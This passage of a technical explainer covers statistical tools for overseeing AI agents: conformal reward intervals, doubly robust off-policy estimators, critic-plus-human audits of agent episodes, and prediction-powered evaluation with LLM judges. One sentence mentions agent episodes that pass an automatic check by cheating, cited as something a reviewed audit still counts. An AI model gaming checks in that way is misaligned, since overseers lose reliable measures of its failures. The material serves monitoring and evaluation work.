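The lower limit holds no matter how inaccurate the critic is, although a worse critic produces wider ranges. The upper limit also requires that no two differences are equal. Both limits assume that the old and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new policy, a new mix of tasks, or several estimates from one episode can break this assumption.

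*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) stresses that the guarantee is an average over many episodes and doesn't apply to any particular state. This is a serious weakness when failures are rare. Suppose 94% of episodes pass and the critic always outputs 0.94. Its error is 0.06 for every pass and 0.94 for every failure, so the 90% range is 0.88 to 1.00. This range meets the guarantee because it contains the results of 94% of episodes, but it misses every failure.

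Guyer and Dietterich reverse the method to produce an alarm. The user chooses an acceptable range for the agent's total reward, and the system estimates the chance of finishing within it. A model predicts the distribution of total reward, and the system then corrects that prediction using held-out episodes. For example, the model might give a 5% chance that the total reward will be below 10. If 12% of held-out episodes finished below the 5th percentile the model predicted for them, the corrected chance is about 12%. The system alerts the user when the chance of an acceptable result falls below a threshold such as 99%.

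The method worked well in tests on StarCraft II and on managing an invasive species, but high thresholds require plenty of data. With $n$ held-out episodes, its lower bound on the chance of success can't exceed $(n-1)/(n+1)$, so it can't reach 0.99 with fewer than 199 episodes. Checking the alarm at every step also gives it many chances to go off by mistake. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) addresses this with intervals that should contain the agent's whole trajectory at the chosen rate, averaged over starting states.

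Tasks with no natural end are harder, because nobody observes the full return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, add up $k$ observed rewards and fill in the rest with a sample from a learned distribution of returns. They also draw their test cases at random from many episodes, to reduce the dependence between neighbouring steps, and weight the draw to match the states that the agent will face. With enough data, the share of returns inside the ranges falls short of the target by no more than

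$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w - w| + \sqrt{2L\gamma^k W}$$

Here $\hat w$ and $w$ are the estimated and correct weights, $L$ limits how tightly returns can cluster around one value, and $W$ measures the error in the learned distribution. The formula doesn't cover pass-or-fail returns.

In two simulated tasks, about 90% of returns fell inside the 90% ranges, while ranges taken directly from the learned distribution contained too few returns. But filling in the missing rewards brings back the problem Ilyas and colleagues found, because the test again depends partly on the model's own predictions. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.8, so observing five rewards shrinks the second term of the formula to 57% of its original size. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reduction would take about 111 rewards.

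The correct weights are much harder to estimate when the held-out episodes come from a different policy. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses this case.

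## What do doubly robust estimators add?

Doubly robust estimators combine a critic's predictions for every episode with observed results from some of them. They can correct an estimate of how often an agent fails, or of how well a new policy would do, even when the observed episodes aren't typical. However, they correct averages, so reviewers can't use them to identify which unread episodes are bad.

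### Why a sample can mislead

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes in a day. The critic flags 50 of them, giving each a 0.40 probability of failure, and gives each of the other 950 a probability of 0.01. Reviewers read all 50 flagged episodes and find 10 failures, then read 95 of the rest, chosen at random, and find 4.

The reviewers read every flagged episode but only a tenth of the rest, and found 14 failures in 145 episodes, a rate of 9.7%. Because flagged episodes are overrepresented in that sample, applying the rate to the whole day would give a misleading total of about 97 failures. The critic's predictions add up to 50 × 0.40 + 950 × 0.01 = 29.5 failures, which may also be wrong.

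The same problem arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The data contain many examples of the actions the old policy preferred and few of the actions the new policy prefers. Running the new policy on fresh tasks would avoid this, but Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that doing so can be expensive, risky or unethical.

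### Combining predictions and weights

In a one-step decision problem, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$. The data come from the old policy $\mu$, and the overseer wants to know the value of the new policy $\pi$.

A model-based estimate uses a learned prediction of the reward, $\hat R(s,a)$, and averages it over the new policy's actions:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat R(s,a)$$

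In longer tasks, a critic's Q-values replace $\hat R$, and fitted Q-evaluation is one way to train the critic. This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but any bias in the predictions carries over to it.

Importance weighting doesn't need predictions. It multiplies each observed reward by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

and averages the results. An action that the new policy takes twice as often as the old one therefore counts double. The average is unbiased if the weights are right and the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. But a few large weights can dominate it.

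The one-step doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and adds the weighted error:

$$V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big)$$

It is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulates, if either the predictions or the weights are right:

- If the weights are right, $\rho\hat R(s,a)$ averages to $\hat V(s)$ over the old policy's actions. The predictions cancel, which leaves the average of $\rho r$, the true value.
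- If the predictions are right, the error $r - \hat R(s,a)$ averages zero for every action, so wrong weights have nothing to distort.

Jiang and Li add that the records used to correct a model's predictions must not be the ones it was trained on. Overseers can split the records into parts and use each part to correct the predictions of a model trained on the others.

In the cup example, the robot at step 1 tightens its grip (worth 0.80) two times in three and otherwise hurries (worth 0.50). Suppose a new policy tightens its grip nine times in ten at that step and is otherwise the same, so its true value there is 0.77. The table shows what each method would give with unlimited data. The wrong critic values tightening the grip at 0.90. The wrong weights are computed as if the old policy tightened its grip only half the time.

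| What is wrong | Model-based estimate | Importance weighting | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Critic | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Weights | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

When both are wrong, the remaining bias is the average product of their errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat\rho - \rho)\,(R - \hat R)\big]$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the weight used and $R$ is the true expected reward. When the errors in the weights and the critic are both small, the error in the doubly robust estimate is therefore much smaller, but large errors in the weights can make the estimate worse than the critic alone. If the overseer believed that the old policy had tightened its grip only three times in ten, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.66, which is off by 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the critic alone.

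### Completing the audit

In an audit, the "action" is the decision to read an episode. An episode that reviewers read with probability $q_i$ gets a weight of $1/q_i$, and an unread episode gets a weight of 0. If $p_i$ is the critic's predicted probability of failure and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of failures is

$$\sum_{\text{all } i} p_i \;+ \sum_{i \text{ read}} \frac{y_i - p_i}{q_i}$$

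The critic expected 20 failures among the 50 flagged episodes, and reviewers found 10, so the correction there is −10. It expected 0.95 failures among the 95 others that they read, and they found 4. Each of those episodes stands for ten, so the correction is 10 × 3.05 = 30.5. The total is

$$29.5 - 10 + 30.5 = 50$$

About 40 of the 50 failures are among the unflagged episodes, so the critic flagged only about a fifth of them.

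The weights are correct here because the reviewers chose the probabilities themselves. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that this keeps the estimate valid even if the prediction model is wrong. The critic doesn't have to predict what the reviewers are measuring. For example, the estimate accounts for episodes that pass an automatic check by cheating, as long as reviewers mark them as bad.

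The estimate of 40 is imprecise because it is based on only four failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to almost 100. Even so, the critic's prediction of 9.5 looks too low. If only ten unflagged episodes were bad, a random sample of 95 would include four or more of them about 1% of the time.

Simple weighting gives the same answer, 10 + 4 × 10 = 50, because the critic makes the same prediction for every episode within each group, so its predictions cancel. In this audit, the doubly robust formula doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

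### When the critic saves work

The critic would make the estimate more precise if its predictions differed between the unflagged episodes that failed and those that succeeded. The standard error for the unflagged group is about 19 failures. If the predictions explained half of the variance in the results, it would fall to about 13, the same reduction reviewers would get by reading 173 of the episodes instead of 95.

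That is hard to achieve when failures are rare. Suppose the critic could pick out 30 of the 950 episodes, and half of those 30 failed, compared with about 4% of the whole group. This would explain only about 17% of the variance and reduce the standard error to 17.

Kim's results show how many reviews a predictor can save. Let $n^*$ be the number of reviews needed without one, $N$ the number of episodes it scores, and $R^2$ the share of variance it explains. With random selection, the number of reviews needed for the same precision is

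$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - R^2}}$$

With $n^* = 200$, $N = 2{,}000$ and $R^2 = 0.70$, 65 reviews are enough. An $R^2$ of 0.17 would require 169 reviews, and an $R^2$ of 0 would require all 200. Scoring more episodes has diminishing returns, because $n$ never falls below $n^*(1 - R^2)$.

Reviewers can also gain precision by reading more of the episodes on which the critic is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues prove in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) that the best probability of reviewing an episode is proportional to the square root of the critic's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. For a calibrated critic that predicts $p$, this square root is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the predictions of 0.40 for flagged episodes and 0.01 for the rest were right, reviewers should be about five times as likely to read a given flagged episode as a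 given unflagged one. With 145 reviews, they would read about 30 of the flagged episodes and 115 of the rest.

This plan is best for counting failures, but reading all 50 flagged episodes is better for finding them, so an overseer who wants to do both has to compromise. A simple plan may not need many more reviews, since varying the review rate between two groups saved at most 12.9% of reviews in Kim's calculations.

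### An average is not a ranking

The audit shows that about 40 unflagged episodes are bad, but reviewers have found only four. The calculation doesn't identify the other 36. Spreading the correction evenly over the unflagged episodes would raise each prediction from 0.01 to about 0.04 without changing their order.

The individual terms in the formula can't be used to rank episodes either, because they make sense only when added together. An unflagged episode contributes 0.01 + 10 × 0.99 = 9.91 if reviewers read it and mark it as bad, −0.09 if they read it and mark it as good, and 0.01 if they don't read it.

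The estimate can still lead to a better ranking. If separate totals for each type of task showed that the critic misses most failures in database work, for example, reviewers could read more of those episodes. They could also compare two critics by the share of all failures each flags. But they would need a better critic or more reading to find particular episodes.

### Estimates over many steps

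In a longer task, every action changes what happens next, so the weights have to account for the whole sequence. Jiang and Li apply the one-step formula repeatedly, working back from the end of the episode:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the corrected estimate from step $t$, and it is 0 after the last step. The average of $D_0$ over many episodes estimates the new policy's value. Writing out all the steps gives the form that Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use:

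$$D_0 = \hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\big[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the weights up to step $t$. The part in square brackets is the TD error minus the estimated advantage, so it contains the critic's errors and the effects of luck, but not the effect of choosing a better or worse action. When the robot's grip slipped in the cup example, the bracket was −0.23, the part of the drop that was due to luck.

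Jiang and Li prove that a more accurate $\hat Q$ reduces the variance caused by the old policy's choice of actions. Even a perfect $\hat Q$ leaves the variance caused by random events. They also prove that no unbiased estimator can remove this variance if overseers assume almost nothing about how the task works.

They tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, using 5,000 episodes of random actions to evaluate new policies. With the best split of the data between training the critic and correcting it, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than importance weighting that used all the data. In a sailing task, a version of importance weighting matched it in two of four comparisons.

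In another experiment, the researchers used the estimates to decide whether to replace a policy. The doubly robust method led to larger improvements when the candidate policies were mostly good, and it was about as safe as importance weighting when the researchers deliberately produced bad ones.

Thomas and Brunskill refined the estimator by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for all episodes at that step. Without this division, an episode with a weight of 9 in a sample of three would count as three whole episodes. Their weighted doubly robust estimator has a small bias that disappears as data accumulates, but much less variance. In one grid-world test, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of any other method's.

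They also built two tasks to show when a purely model-based estimate does better or worse than the weighted estimator. In one, the model could not represent the task correctly, so its error stopped falling as data accumulated, while the weighted estimator's error kept falling. In the other, the model quickly became accurate and beat the weighted estimator, because multiplying random events by noisy weights added variance to the weighted estimate.

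Another method, MAGIC, uses weighted data for the early steps of an episode and the model for the rest. It makes an estimate for each of several switching points and blends them to minimise the estimated error. MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of the two approaches, though it did slightly worse than the model in the task that favoured the model.

### Long episodes and missing data

Small differences between policies can make the weights unusable over many steps. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and the new one chooses the first action 75% of the time. The weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and their average square, or second moment, is

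$$\tfrac12 (1.5)^2 + \tfrac12 (0.5)^2 = 1.25$$

Over 50 independent steps, the second moment of the product of the weights is $1.25^{50}$, or about 70,000. By a common rule of thumb, a million old episodes would be about as informative as 14 from the new policy. A good critic makes the errors smaller, but the same weights still multiply those that remain. The audit avoids this problem because each episode involves only one decision, whether to read it.

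If the old policy never took an action, weighting its data cannot make up for the missing coverage and show what would have happened. Thomas and Brunskill assume that the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take, which usually rules out old policies that always act the same way in the same state.

The same assumption applies to an audit. Suppose reviewers can't open 100 of the unflagged episodes because they contain confidential data. The critic will still predict one failure among them, and the formula can't correct that prediction. The overseer should report those episodes separately.

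### What the benchmarks found

In practice, the combined methods have no consistent advantage. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was clearly best. In 30.0% of cases, MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation had an error within 10% of the lowest, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7% for the best method based only on weights.

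Combined methods helped most when the model was badly wrong or there was plenty of data. They could do worse than the critic alone when the task was long or random, or when the researchers had to estimate the old policy's action probabilities. The difference between the policies sometimes mattered more than the length of the task. When the task was short and the policies were similar, lengthening the task made the estimates about 10 times worse, while increasing the difference between the policies by a comparable amount made them about 100 times worse.

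*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on simulated robots and mazes. It measured how well each method ranked whole policies. Such rankings are easier to use for choosing an agent than for choosing episodes to review. The rank correlation was 0.69 on tasks with broad data and policies similar to those that produced it, but 0.25 on tasks with narrower data and less similar policies.

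On the tasks with broad data, learned models and fitted Q-evaluation clearly beat methods based only on weights. On the harder tasks, one version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest average error, but importance weighting and the doubly robust method ranked policies better. When another version of fitted Q-evaluation failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, the kind of error that most concerns an overseer.

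These results may understate how well weights can work, because Fu and colleagues had to estimate the old policies' action probabilities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports more accurate doubly robust estimates with policies that act more randomly, and notes that many real systems can log the exact probabilities. Model-based methods have also improved. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes a 2024 method as the state of the art on Fu and colleagues' benchmark and uses the doubly robust method as a classic baseline.

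### Evaluating language models

Researchers now use the same idea to evaluate language models, usually with a judge model in place of a critic. The judge scores every response, and people label a small sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, popularised a simple version for random samples:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

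The first term is the average prediction $f$ for $N$ unlabelled responses, and the second is the average error on $n$ labelled ones. This is the doubly robust formula with equal weights, which survey statisticians have long called the difference estimator.

Suppose 20% of responses are bad and people label 200 of them. The labels alone give a 95% margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. If a judge also scores 10,000 other responses and its scores reduce the unexplained variance from 0.16 to 0.06, the margin falls to 3.5 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions don't improve precision but don't make the result invalid, as long as the predictor wasn't trained on the labelled sample.

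Poor predictions can still widen the interval in the original version. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the predictions by a number $\lambda$ chosen from the data. The method ignores the judge when $\lambda = 0$ and matches the original formula when $\lambda = 1$, so the interval is essentially never wider than it would be using the labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which estimates language models' failure rates, includes PPI++ among the methods it tries to improve on.

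The simple formula can fail if people choose which responses to label. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of paid raters who decline to judge highly sensitive content. The paper's estimator learns weights to correct for this, and it is valid if either the weights or the predicted ratings are good enough. In simulations, its confidence intervals remained reliable under more bias than those of prediction-powered methods. But unlike the weights in a planned audit, these weights are estimates, and they add a lot of variance when some kinds of content rarely get a rating.

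Evaluating a new language model from an old one's responses is much harder, because each token is a step. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five model configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's ratings as the reference. The first method tested was reweighting old responses. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, from under 1% to over 80% of the actual sample size. Yet the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

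The spread of the weights had improved, but the coverage had not. When a new configuration differed meaningfully from the old model, only 19% to 49% of the old responses were of a kind that the new configuration would typically write. An overseer who checks only the effective sample size could miss the poor coverage.

Generating new responses and scoring them with a corrected judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust method that also applied a weighted correction from the old responses ranked 94.1% correctly, so the correction added nothing. When overseers can run the new model, new responses are more useful than reweighted old ones.

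The judge still needed checking on each configuration. Landesberg and Narayan used a small sample of reference ratings to test whether its average error was zero. The judge passed for three configurations but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, where the true average was 0.31 lower than the judge's scores implied. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

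Reviewers may also want to change their plans during an audit, for example by reading more database episodes after finding a failure in one. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes that assumption for ranking language models. Reviewers who adapt in this way should record the probability of reading each episode when they choose it, and keep that probability above zero for every episode.
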